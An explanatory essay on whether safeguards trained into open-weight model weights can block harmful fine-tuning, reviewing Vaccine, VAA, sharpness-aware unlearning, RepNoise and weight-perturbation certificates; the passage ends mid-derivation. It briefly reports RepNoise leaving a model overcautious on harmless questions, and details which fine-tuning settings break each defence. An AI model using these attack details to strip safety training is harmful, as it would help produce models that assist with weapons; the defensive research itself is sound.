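# Whether local safeguards on model weights can rule out all nearby paths to harmful capability

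## What it would mean to block every nearby path

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, are published for anyone to download. A large language model has billions of them. Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training so that it refuses to help with things like building a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo this with further training, known as harmful fine-tuning. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed ways to modify the weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, becomes too expensive or ruins the model. It is still unclear whether any of these defences rules out every affordable way to turn the released weights into a model that is both harmful and useful.

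The answer matters more as open models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. Developers also cannot withdraw a model's weights once they have published them, though they can release a closed model's weights later, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some developers now require evidence of safety before release. Under a policy published in December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek must test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its own online service. It may not publish the weights of its most capable models without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).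 What could count as such evidence depends heavily on what a defence inside the weights can guarantee.

### How further training moves the weights

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from a finished model. The trainer takes a batch of examples, each a prompt with the answer the model ought to give, and computes the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting those answers. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. The trainer shifts all the weights slightly against the gradient, the loss on those examples falls, and the cycle starts again. In its simplest form one step is

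$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the full list of weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far each step goes. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into moves, and most of those in use are more elaborate than this one. It helps to picture the model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training as a path through that space.

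Safety training and harmful fine-tuning use the same procedure with different examples. A developer who trains a model to refuse moves the model's weights some distance, and an attacker can move them again by fine-tuning.

Companies that run closed models supplement safety training by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse and suspending accounts. These safeguards run on the company's own computers, outside the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model on another machine without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for this reason. Any protection that survives release therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

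### The attacker moves second

The defender publishes one set of defended weights and cannot change them afterwards. The attacker, who has those weights, then chooses the training examples, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) base their threat model in *A Few Steps Further* on this order. They infer that a defender cannot win by training for longer than the attacker, because the attacker sees the defended weights before choosing a training budget.

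A model that complies with every dangerous request but has lost its fluency and general knowledge is of little use to anyone. Zloczower and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the attacked model is harmful and keeps its general ability. A defence can either keep the model from becoming harmful or make it lose its general ability in the process. The harmful loss $L_h$ is the model's average prediction error on answers that fulfil harmful requests, and the capability loss $L_c$ is its average error on general tasks. The attacker wants both losses to be low.

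Attackers also differ in resources. Tse and colleagues sort them into ordinary users, who rely on off-the-shelf tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with data and computing power comparable to the model developer's. These groups cannot be treated separately, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. The relevant resources are therefore those of the most capable actor willing to share the result, which may far exceed the typical misuser's.

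*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or to distil the released one, which means training a fresh model to imitate its outputs. This exclusion is hard to avoid, because such attackers end up with new weights, and no preparation of the released weights can control how the new ones respond to training. By the same reasoning, a defence might at best make it about as hard to get a harmful model from the released weights as to build a new one.

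Rosati and colleagues also distinguish deliberate attacks from accidents. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a defence that slows this down may be worth having even though a determined attacker would get past it. The claim here concerns the determined attacker.

### The claim and its quantifiers

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define what a defence must achieve, distinguishes strong from weak resistance. A model is strongly resistant if no amount of training can push it past a set level of harmfulness, and weakly resistant if doing so takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

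Casper and colleagues, a group of researchers from universities, companies and the UK AI Security Institute, think safeguards cannot block every nearby path to harmful capability. In their survey of sixteen open problems, they say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so practical techniques can only make this sufficiently difficult. They estimate that the best defences have withstood several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when tested by outside teams, although the developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They are unsure whether anyone can build in enough resistance to matter, since even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also found that tamper resistance was not yet common practice. Of the ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025 that they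 examined, none had a technical report that mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI had reported testing its model under tampering.

If Casper and colleagues are right, any claim of resistance worth making has to name a budget. It also needs a few definitions.

An attack $A$ is a complete recipe: the data, the optimiser, the step sizes, which weights may move, how long training lasts and any preparation beforehand. An attack family $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of attacks that a claim covers. The reachable set is every model that some attack in the family can produce from the released weights $\theta_0$ within a budget $B$. Recovery time is the number of steps one attack needs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

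$$\tau_\epsilon(\theta_0; A) = \min\{\, t \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}[L_h(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\},$$

the first step at which the harmful loss falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. If it never does, the recovery time is infinite. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the randomness in the attack, such as the order in which the examples come up.

One run may reach the threshold well before that average does, and an attacker can start several runs and keep the best. The formula also accounts only for harm. A defence might have a short recovery time and still succeed if it makes the model useless when attacked. Rosati and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model's loss of usefulness stays within a fixed tolerance.

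With a second threshold $\kappa$ for capability loss, the full claim reads:

> For every attack $A$ in $\mathcal{F}$ and every step $t$ that $A$ reaches within budget $B$, $L_h(\theta_t) > \epsilon$ or $L_c(\theta_t) > \kappa$.

Blocking every nearby path means that the reachable set contains no model that is both harmful and useful. The order of the quantifiers matters because the defender fixes the weights before the attacker chooses an attack, so the claim must hold for every attack in the family. A single recipe with one step at which both losses are low would refute it, so the defender needs an argument that covers the whole family. One such argument is a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on recovery time or cost for every attack in the family.

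A claim to block every nearby path is only as strong as the family of attacks it covers. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines resistance precisely, but only for an attacker who freezes a simple linear model and trains one new layer on top of it by gradient descent. This setting is mathematically clean but covers few attacks. A realistic family has to include training on data the defender has never seen, since the attacker will not use the defender's examples. It should also include attacks designed with the defence in mind. Someone who holds the weights can also do more than fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting weights), quantisation (storing them at lower precision) and merging two models among the changes that can impair safety. A model can also answer from a textbook pasted into the prompt, without having learned the subject. Resistance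 to fine-tuning is therefore necessary but not sufficient for general tamper resistance.

### Failed attacks and safe neighbourhoods

Most of the evidence for existing defences comes from experiments in which a team defends a model, runs a number of attacks and reports that the model stayed safe. These experiments show that particular attack recipes, run for a particular length of time, did not produce a harmful and useful model. They can give good reason to think that an attacker of modest skill will struggle, but they do not show that other recipes will fail, even very similar ones. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recommended checking that doubling the length of an attack does not make it more successful and observed that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but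 not 1,000.

The same gap affects safety testing in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. More varied and determined attacks raise this lower bound, but establishing an upper bound needs a different kind of argument.

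Under a local guarantee, no model within distance $r$ of the released weights is harmful, where $r$ is a straight-line distance in a space with billions of dimensions. This covers infinitely many models, more than any experiment could test. But an attacker can change the weights by more than $r$, and the guarantee doesn't cover the models beyond that distance.

Suppose a defender has proved that no model within distance 1 of the original weights is harmful. A model at distance 3 is both harmful and useful, and an attacker's training run moves the weights straight toward it by 0.01 at each step. For the first 100 steps, the run stays inside the safe region, and every test confirms the defender's proof. At about step 300, the run reaches the harmful model. The proof is still correct, because it covers only models within distance 1.

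The proof does guarantee some delay. Steps of 0.01 cannot move the weights more than a distance of 1 in 100 steps, so any attack with steps of that size or smaller needs more than 100 to produce a harmful model. In general, a safe radius $r$ and a maximum step length $s$ guarantee a recovery time above $r/s$, but the attacker chooses $s$. With steps of 0.05, the guarantee falls to 20 steps and the attacker can reach the harmful model in 60, provided that steps of that size still make progress and do not damage the model. The example also favours the defender by assuming a proven safe radius. Defences of this kind train the model to withstand the disturbances that the training procedure happens to find, which makes a safe neighbourhood more likely but does not prove that one exists.

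### Near in weights, near in cost

So far "nearby" has meant a short distance in weights. But an attacker cares about how much effort a path takes, which can be high even when the distance is short, or low when it is long.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs $a \times b \times x$ for an input $x$. Starting from $a = b = 1$, multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves every output the same but moves the weights a distance of about 9 without any training. A change like this, which alters the weights but not the behaviour, is called a reparameterisation. It also changes how the model responds to training. A small gradient step alters the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which rises from 2 to just over 100, so the model learns about fifty times as fast at the same learning rate. The safe region changes shape too. If every point within distance 1 was safe before,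 the matching region around the new point is ten times longer along $a$ and ten times thinner along $b$, so steps of 0.01 along $b$ reach its edge in 10 moves instead of 100.

Language models also have such symmetries. In their paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues prove that after a linear change of weights that preserves the loss, plain gradient descent behaves like a different optimiser started from the original weights. A guarantee that depends only on the model's outputs must therefore hold for the fastest-training version an attacker can switch to with little compute. They count only the training steps after the change, so a claim about total compute must add the compute used to make it.

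A model can also be close in weights but take many training steps to reach. In standard results on gradient descent, the number of steps needed grows with the distance to the target and with the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. High curvature forces small steps. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues doubt that increasing the distance will work, because the weights of a pretrained model already lie close to good solutions for many tasks, and methods that tried to push them further from harmful ones have proved ineffective. They think curvature is more promising to control. If they are right, there will usually be harmful models close in weights, and the realistic aim is to increase the number of steps needed to reach them.

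Most current defences do not aim to bound that cost. Zloczower and colleagues classify fifteen of them and find that each makes narrow assumptions about the attacker. Broadly, the methods take four approaches. Some protect a neighbourhood around the model by training it to keep refusing when its weights or internal activations shift by a bounded amount. Some disrupt the internal representations that harmful text produces, so that later training has less to build on. Others use a simulated trajectory, in which the developer rehearses a short attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack goes badly. The rest shape the model along chosen directions in weight space, for instance so that a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the capability loss.

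## Vaccine and sharpness-aware unlearning: protecting a neighbourhood

Ordinary safety training produces a model that refuses harmful requests at one point in weight space, the point where training stops. Nothing in that training makes slightly different models refuse too, and the first steps of harmful fine-tuning lead to exactly such models. The neighbourhood defences therefore disturb the model during safety training. Zloczower and colleagues find the same objective behind several of these methods. In simplified form it is

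$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \delta).$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the model's average error on safe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The symbol $\delta$ stands for a disturbance, and the perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every disturbance the developer wants the model to withstand. The inner maximization finds the disturbance that damages safety most, and the outer minimization searches for weights at which even that disturbance does little damage.

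### Three choices of neighbourhood

The methods differ mainly in what they put into $\Delta$. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. It adds a shift to the activations at every layer and caps the combined size of the shifts at a radius $\rho$. The motivation was an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on data with a growing share of harmful examples. As the share rose, the activations on the original safety examples drifted further from their values before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues conjectured that this drift breaks the safety training.

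Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, perturb the weights themselves. For unlearning, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is a forget loss, which is low when the model no longer has the unwanted knowledge, and a second term protects general ability. The perturbation set contains every weight change with a straight-line length of at most $\rho$. The technique comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing method that steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes make little difference.

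Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, also disturb the weights. They noticed that fine-tuning removes some refusals much sooner than others. They ran a trial attack and counted how often each safety example switched from a safe answer to a harmful one. Examples that switched at least once formed a vulnerable group, and many of them failed again when the task or the share of harmful data changed. Their method, VAA, computes a separate worst weight change for each group. A sampler then draws more training examples from whichever group has the higher loss, so the model cannot do well on average by neglecting the vulnerable group.

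Vaccine and VAA address a problem with fine-tuning services, where a company trains its own model on a customer's data. An attacker using such a service controls only the data, whereas someone who has released weights controls the whole training run.

### One training update

Nobody can search a set with billions of dimensions for its worst member at every training step. All three methods use the same shortcut, which treats the loss near the current model as a straight slope. On a straight slope, the most damaging move of length $\rho$ points directly uphill:

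$$\delta^* = \rho \, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{safe}} \rVert}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of its safety loss is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. With a radius of 0.01, the estimated worst move is $(0.006, 0.008)$. The trainer shifts the weights by that amount and computes a second gradient there. It then restores the original weights and takes an ordinary training step with the second gradient. In Vaccine, the first pass computes gradients for the activations instead of the weights, and the second pass runs the model with the shifts added to the activations.

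Computing two gradients takes about twice as long as computing one. Huang and colleagues measured 0.73 seconds per step on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.37 for ordinary safety training. VAA phases in the disturbance, which reduces its training time to about one and a half times that of ordinary safety training.

Fan and colleagues show what this procedure rewards. To a first approximation, the disturbed loss equals

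$$L_f(\theta) + \rho \, \lVert \nabla L_f(\theta) \rVert,$$

where $L_f$ is the forget loss. The second term is the steepness of the slope at the current weights, so training favours places where the slope is shallow. If an attacker starts from such a place, the first few steps undo little of the unlearning. The slope further out does not enter the formula.

The direction of the shift matters a good deal. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's loss-increasing shift with random noise, they could reduce harmful answers only by giving up much of the model's accuracy on the customer's task.

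### What the original tests found

Huang and colleagues attacked Vaccine by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest from a harmless task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The attack made 20 passes over the data and used LoRA, which saves compute by training small add-on matrices instead of the original weights. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that an automatic classifier marks as unsafe. After the attack, Llama 2 scored 55.2 with ordinary safety training and 48.2 with Vaccine. The gap was widest, at 9.8 points, when 5 per cent of the data was harmful, and it shrank to 3.4 points at 20 per cent.

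Even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, the model with Vaccine had a harmful score of 42.4, so Vaccine made a fairly unsafe model somewhat safer. Raising the radius $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2, but also lowered accuracy on film reviews from 94.4 to 89.0 per cent.

Fan and colleagues used much smaller attacks. They removed biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and then retrained it on 20 to 60 examples of the removed material. The table gives the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25 per cent.

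| Attack on the unlearned model | Plain unlearning | Sharpness-aware unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

The defence slows relearning. When the attacker trains on 20 examples for one pass, accuracy stays close to guessing. But with 60 examples, which is still a tiny attack, the attacker regained nearly four-fifths as much accuracy as from the model with plain unlearning. These tests used a radius of 0.01. At 0.001 the method gave little protection, and at 0.1 the disturbances interfered with the unlearning itself, so the developer cannot protect a larger neighbourhood just by increasing the radius.

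Chen and colleagues tested VAA against an attack with the same data mix used to test Vaccine, 100 harmful examples among 1,000, but let the attack change all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model over five passes. On the film-review task, the harmful score was 32.9 with ordinary safety training, 27.7 with Vaccine and 20.0 with VAA. VAA without the grouping scored 26.4, so the grouping accounted for about half of the reduction from ordinary safety training. With 200 harmful examples, VAA's score rose to 25.3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VAA does not fully prevent the breakdown of safety training, and suggest combining it with techniques such as watermarking that make a model's outputs traceable.

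*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine with Booster, which simulates a harmful training step and trains the model so that the step has less effect. Each update computes the safety gradient with Vaccine's shifted activations and adds Booster's correction. The attack was one pass over 500 harmful examples. Llama 2 refused all ten test prompts under every defence before the attack. Afterwards it refused two with the combined defence, three with Vaccine alone and five with Booster alone. But the combined defence did best on OpenAI's automatic moderation score, where lower is safer, with 0.315 against 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster.

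These differences are too small to rank the three. When Akram and colleagues repeated the combined run with identical settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two. They also didn't test an undefended model, so we can't tell how much any of the defences helped. Still, each version lost at least half of its refusals after a single short attack.

### Training against a disturbance and proving safety against it

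These results support the modest claim that training against an approximate worst-case disturbance to the weights makes some attacks less effective. A proof that no disturbance within a stated radius makes the model harmful would be much stronger. A proof that no training path within an attacker's budget leads to a harmful and useful model would be stronger still, because a path can leave that radius.

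The modest claim does not imply that all nearby weights are safe, because a step along the gradient can miss the worst case. Take a model with weights $a$ and $b$, both at zero, and a safety loss that rises as $3a + 100b^2$. The gradient there points along $a$, and a move of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.3. An equally long move along $b$ raises it by 1, but a defence that trains only against the gradient direction would miss it. Training also lowers the loss on the safety examples in the developer's dataset, but an attacker can ask about other things.

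Vaccine's training also falls short of supporting a claim about weights, because its radius applies to activations. Even a proof that the model tolerates every activation shift up to $\rho$ would cover only weight changes that shift the activations by at most $\rho$. A weight change that barely shifts activations on the developer's examples might shift them much further on the attacker's.

### Certified bounds on weight changes

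Mathematicians can prove that a network's outputs are stable inside a ball of weights, and for small networks the proof is quite simple. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that classify inputs by giving each class a score and picking the highest. The margin is the winning class's score minus another class's score, and the prediction stays the same as long as every such margin is positive. The paper bounds how far the margin can fall if every weight may change by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction.

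The last layer is the easiest case. If only its weights change, the margin moves by at most

$$2 \epsilon \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the activations that enter the layer. If they sum to 50 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the margin can fall by at most 1. A class that leads by 3 is then certain to win, whatever the changes are and however someone found them. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the margin might fall by 5, and the proof no longer guarantees the prediction. It may still be correct, since the bound describes the worst that could happen.

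A change in an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, and each can magnify the resulting error. The bound therefore multiplies the error by a factor for each later layer and adds up the contributions of all the changed layers. If every later layer can triple an error, one from the first layer of a four-layer network can grow 27-fold. In a network with 32 layers, the depth of a mid-sized language model, it can grow more than 600 trillion-fold. Tsai and colleagues likewise conclude from their formula that only small perturbations are workable, because errors grow so rapidly through the layers.

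Their main experiments used a four-layer network with about 110,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They added the bound to the training loss, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.01, and then attacked the weights for 200 steps. Across a range of attack strengths, the best network kept about twice as much accuracy as an ordinary one. Training against simulated weight attacks without the bound was not effective. This may also be a weakness of Vaccine, VAA and sharpness-aware unlearning, which all rely on simulated disturbances without a bound, but a result from a digit classifier is weak evidence about language models.

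The theorems of Tsai and colleagues are for networks much simpler than language models, and they certify one prediction on one input. A refusal is a long series of predictions, each a choice among many thousands of word fragments, and a safety certificate for a language model would have to cover every harmful request in every phrasing.

### Why fine-tuning can leave the ball

In the tests of Tsai and colleagues, the attack stays inside the ball because the procedure clips each weight back to within the permitted distance of its starting value after every step. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such rule, and, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, nothing keeps an attacker inside the protected region once the weights are public.

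How soon a run leaves the ball depends on the ball's radius and the length of the steps. Chen and colleagues attacked their model with AdamW, a common optimiser that can move every weight by about the learning rate in a single step. With their learning rate of 0.00003 and roughly 7 billion weights, such a step covers a straight-line distance of about 2.5, which is 250 times the radius that Fan and colleagues trained for. Even a perfect proof for a ball of that radius would therefore not guarantee that the attack is delayed by a single step.

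A limit on each weight separately, as in the theorems of Tsai and colleagues, would be more useful. At the same learning rate, a weight would need more than 300 steps to move by 0.01. The attacker could take fewer steps by raising the learning rate, but this might damage the model. But proving any such bound is difficult for a network as deep as a language model.

These figures are a poor guide to how well the defences work in practice, because the benefits of training inside a small ball often extend beyond it. The attacks of Fan and colleagues probably left their tiny ball almost at once, and the defence still slowed relearning. But the only evidence of protection outside the ball is experimental, and Zloczower and colleagues found that the protection usually wore off under longer attacks.

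### Harm at a constant distance

Some defences for fine-tuning services try to stop an attacker from moving a model far from its safety-trained weights by penalising that distance. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would keep a model safe. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 500 harmful examples and added a penalty that grew with the distance from the starting weights.

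Between steps 60 and 600, the model's harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while its distance from the starting weights changed only from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights had kept changing without moving further from where they started. In a space with so many dimensions, there is vast room to move while staying at the same distance. Training on harmless film reviews without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2.

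Lu and colleagues found two models at almost the same distance in weights from the same starting point, one that mostly refused and one that mostly complied. Closeness in weights therefore does not imply safety, and a developer who measures only how far a model's weights have moved cannot tell the two apart.

The experiment rules out any certificate for this model with a radius of 0.88 or more, provided that the certificate's definition of harm counts a score of 73. It is consistent with a valid certificate of smaller radius. Lu and colleagues used a soft penalty that discouraged distance without forbidding it, so they did not search a fixed ball for its most harmful member. They also had not trained the starting model to resist disturbances, and they tracked harmfulness without testing whether the model kept its general ability.

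They repeated the test with a penalty on the drift of activations, which Huang and colleagues had blamed for broken safety training. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. The amount of drift evidently predicts harm poorly. This undercuts Huang and colleagues' explanation of their method, Vaccine, but the method may still help, because it trains against the most damaging shift of a given size and not just against large shifts.

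Direct tests suggest Vaccine helps a little. Three teams have attacked it with 1,000 examples, 10 per cent of them harmful and the rest film reviews, and measured the harmful score with the same kind of classifier.

| Team | Model | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama, 7B | 32.9 | 27.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.8 | 61.4 |

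The scores vary widely with the model and the training settings, but the reduction is between five and seven points each time. The figures from Chen and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues agree closely with the original ones, even though both groups were promoting rival defences and had no reason to overstate Vaccine's effect. The effect appears to be real but much too small to stop a determined attacker from obtaining a harmful model.

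## RepNoise: removing harmful structure from internal activations

The neighbourhood defences leave a model's harmful knowledge in place and train its refusals to survive a disturbance. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tried to remove that knowledge instead in *Representation Noising* (2024). They cite evidence that ordinary safety training only suppresses harmful abilities or routes around them, which would explain why a short fine-tuning run brings them back. Their method, RepNoise, trains a model until its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, so that they hold less information an attacker could use to restore those abilities.

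### Turning harmful activations into noise

A layer's representation of an input is the set of activations it computes for that input. Representations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. The model's answer depends on the input only through these representations, so if they contained no useful information about a harmful request, the model could not give a useful answer to it.

RepNoise minimises a loss with three terms:

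$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta) + \alpha \, D_{\text{noise}}(\theta) - \beta \, L_h(\theta).$$

The first term is the model's average error on harmless text, in practice safe answers to harmful questions, and it preserves ordinary behaviour. The last term is the harmful loss with a minus sign, so training increases that loss. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces that distance at every layer. This term is needed because a model can raise the harmful loss by making harmful answers unlikely in its last few layers while leaving the earlier ones almost unchanged. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

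To measure the distance, Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of samples. In its basic form,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n, n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z, n)],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are activations from two harmful texts, $n$ and $n'$ are two draws of noise from a bell curve, and $k$ is a similarity score that is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. If the activations form a tight cluster far from the noise, they resemble each other much more than they resemble the noise, and the distance is large. If both collections follow the same distribution, it is zero.

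The training data are 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. Because both answers follow the same question, the noise term and the raised loss apply only to the words of the harmful answer. Applying them to the question as well would damage the model's ability to understand the question it is supposed to refuse.

### The case for slow relearning

The theory behind RepNoise describes fine-tuning as movement through weight space. The probability that training gets from the released weights to harmful ones in a given time depends on how much the loss has to fall and how difficult the paths are. Rosati and colleagues argue that this probability is lowest when the activations carry as little information as possible about harmful inputs. With less information, the model is worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attack starts from a higher loss. They argue that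 the gradients along the paths are also larger, which increases the difficulty term in their formula.

This is better read as a motivation than as a proof of slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues get a simple formula by setting to zero a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. They acknowledge that this term could matter a great deal and might make harmful weights much easier to reach. Counting large gradients as an obstacle is also odd, because gradient descent takes longer steps where the gradient is larger. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for a simple class of losses and conclude that a defender should instead make harmful gradients small.

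Using MMD creates another gap between the theory and the method. In the theory, each harmful text should produce activations that are pure noise and so reveal nothing about it. But MMD compares noise with the pooled activations of many texts. Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn from the same bell curve as the noise, and a layer passes them on unchanged. The pooled activations then match the noise perfectly, yet each one reveals its input exactly. So even a noise term of zero would not show that the information is gone.

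### Results on the tested attacks

Rosati and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it for one pass on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. A classifier then rated the model's answers to unseen harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any attack, all three models in the table scored 0.05.

| Learning rate and number of examples | Undefended | Raised harmful loss, no noise | RepNoise |
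|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.00008, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

These reductions are much larger than Vaccine's in the same tests, where it scored between 0.70 and 0.76 after every attack except the weakest. RepNoise had trained on the same examples that the attacker used, but this seems to have mattered little. When Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm, such as violence or crime, out of the defence's training and attacked with those, the score stayed at or below 0.14.

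The defended model lost at most two points on standard tests of general ability and learned harmless tasks as well as the original. However, it became overcautious, fully answering 71 per cent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88 per cent.

RepNoise also resisted attack on five other models, with scores of at most 0.12. The lowest scores often came from models that had stopped writing coherent text under attack. This still denies the attacker a model that is both harmful and useful, but it is not the slow relearning that the theory describes.

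### How easily the defence fails

The success depended on a narrow choice of settings. Rosati and colleagues changed one thing at a time, and the table shows how each change affected the score of 0.12 in the last row above.

| Change | Score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Attack with a learning rate of 0.0003 | 0.74 |
| Different random seed (two tried) | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Defence trained at twice the learning rate | 0.74 |
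| Defence trained for two passes instead of one | 0.78 |

A second pass over the attack data also broke the defence at the highest of the main learning rates. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and Nguyen and colleagues broke it in independent retests, by reshuffling the attack data and by training for longer.

Protection did not extend far beyond the defender's training data. An attack with 100 examples from the defender's own dataset, repeated 25 times, left the score at 0.06. The same attack with 100 similar questions from another collection, which had different wording and sources, raised it to 0.74. Training the defence on 230 further questions from that collection brought the score down to 0.01, but a defender cannot collect samples of every dataset an attacker might use. A defence built from harmful questions backfired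 when the attacker trained the model on toxic text. After the weakest attack, the defended model scored 0.63 for toxicity, compared with 0.40 for the undefended one.

### Whether the information was gone

Rosati and colleagues also tested whether RepNoise had removed the information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a layer's activations, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The probe was clearly less accurate on an early version of the defended model than on the original model. On the version with the main settings, its accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

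The version with the main settings resisted attacks much better. In a separate comparison, a model with the earlier loss weight scored 0.65 after the strongest attack in the main tests, compared with 0.12 with the main settings. So the more effective defence seems to have removed less of what a probe can read. A linear probe detects only simple patterns, so this is weak evidence about information in general, but it doesn't fit the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information.

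The experiments on the separate loss terms also fit that explanation poorly. A model trained with the noise term but without the raised harmful loss scored 0.77 after the weakest attack, well above the undefended model's 0.47. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may strip out irrelevant detail and leave representations that are easier to learn from.

### Zero information about the label

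RepNoise might have failed under these attacks because it removed too little harmful structure. A method that removed all of it might force an attacker into a long period of retraining. RepNoise's first author, Domenic Rosati, and a partly different team examined this possibility in their October 2026 paper on information content.

Call the answer that the attacker wants the label $Y$, for instance the correct option in a multiple-choice question about weapons, and call the representation $Z$. The mutual information between them is the average amount by which seeing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

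$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty of someone who knows only how often each label occurs, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after they see the representation. With two equally common labels, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A representation that identifies the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, with errors equally likely for either label, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

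Zero mutual information means that the representation and the label are statistically independent, so no decoder of that representation can predict the label better than guessing from the label frequencies. This is a much stronger condition than the failure of a particular probe, because another probe might succeed. No one has shown that RepNoise achieves it, so the zero-information case is a good test of whether removal could ever be a guarantee.

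### Recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues prove that it could not, with a model that has a single weight. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the task is to report it, so $Y = X$. The model's representation, which is also its prediction, is

$$Z = aX.$$

The developer releases the model with $a = 0$. The representation is then 0 for both inputs and carries no information about the label.

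The attacker trains with the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2$. Because $Y = X$ and $X^2 = 1$, this simplifies to

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2.$$

At release the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and its gradient, $a - 1$, is $-1$. One gradient step of size 1 gives

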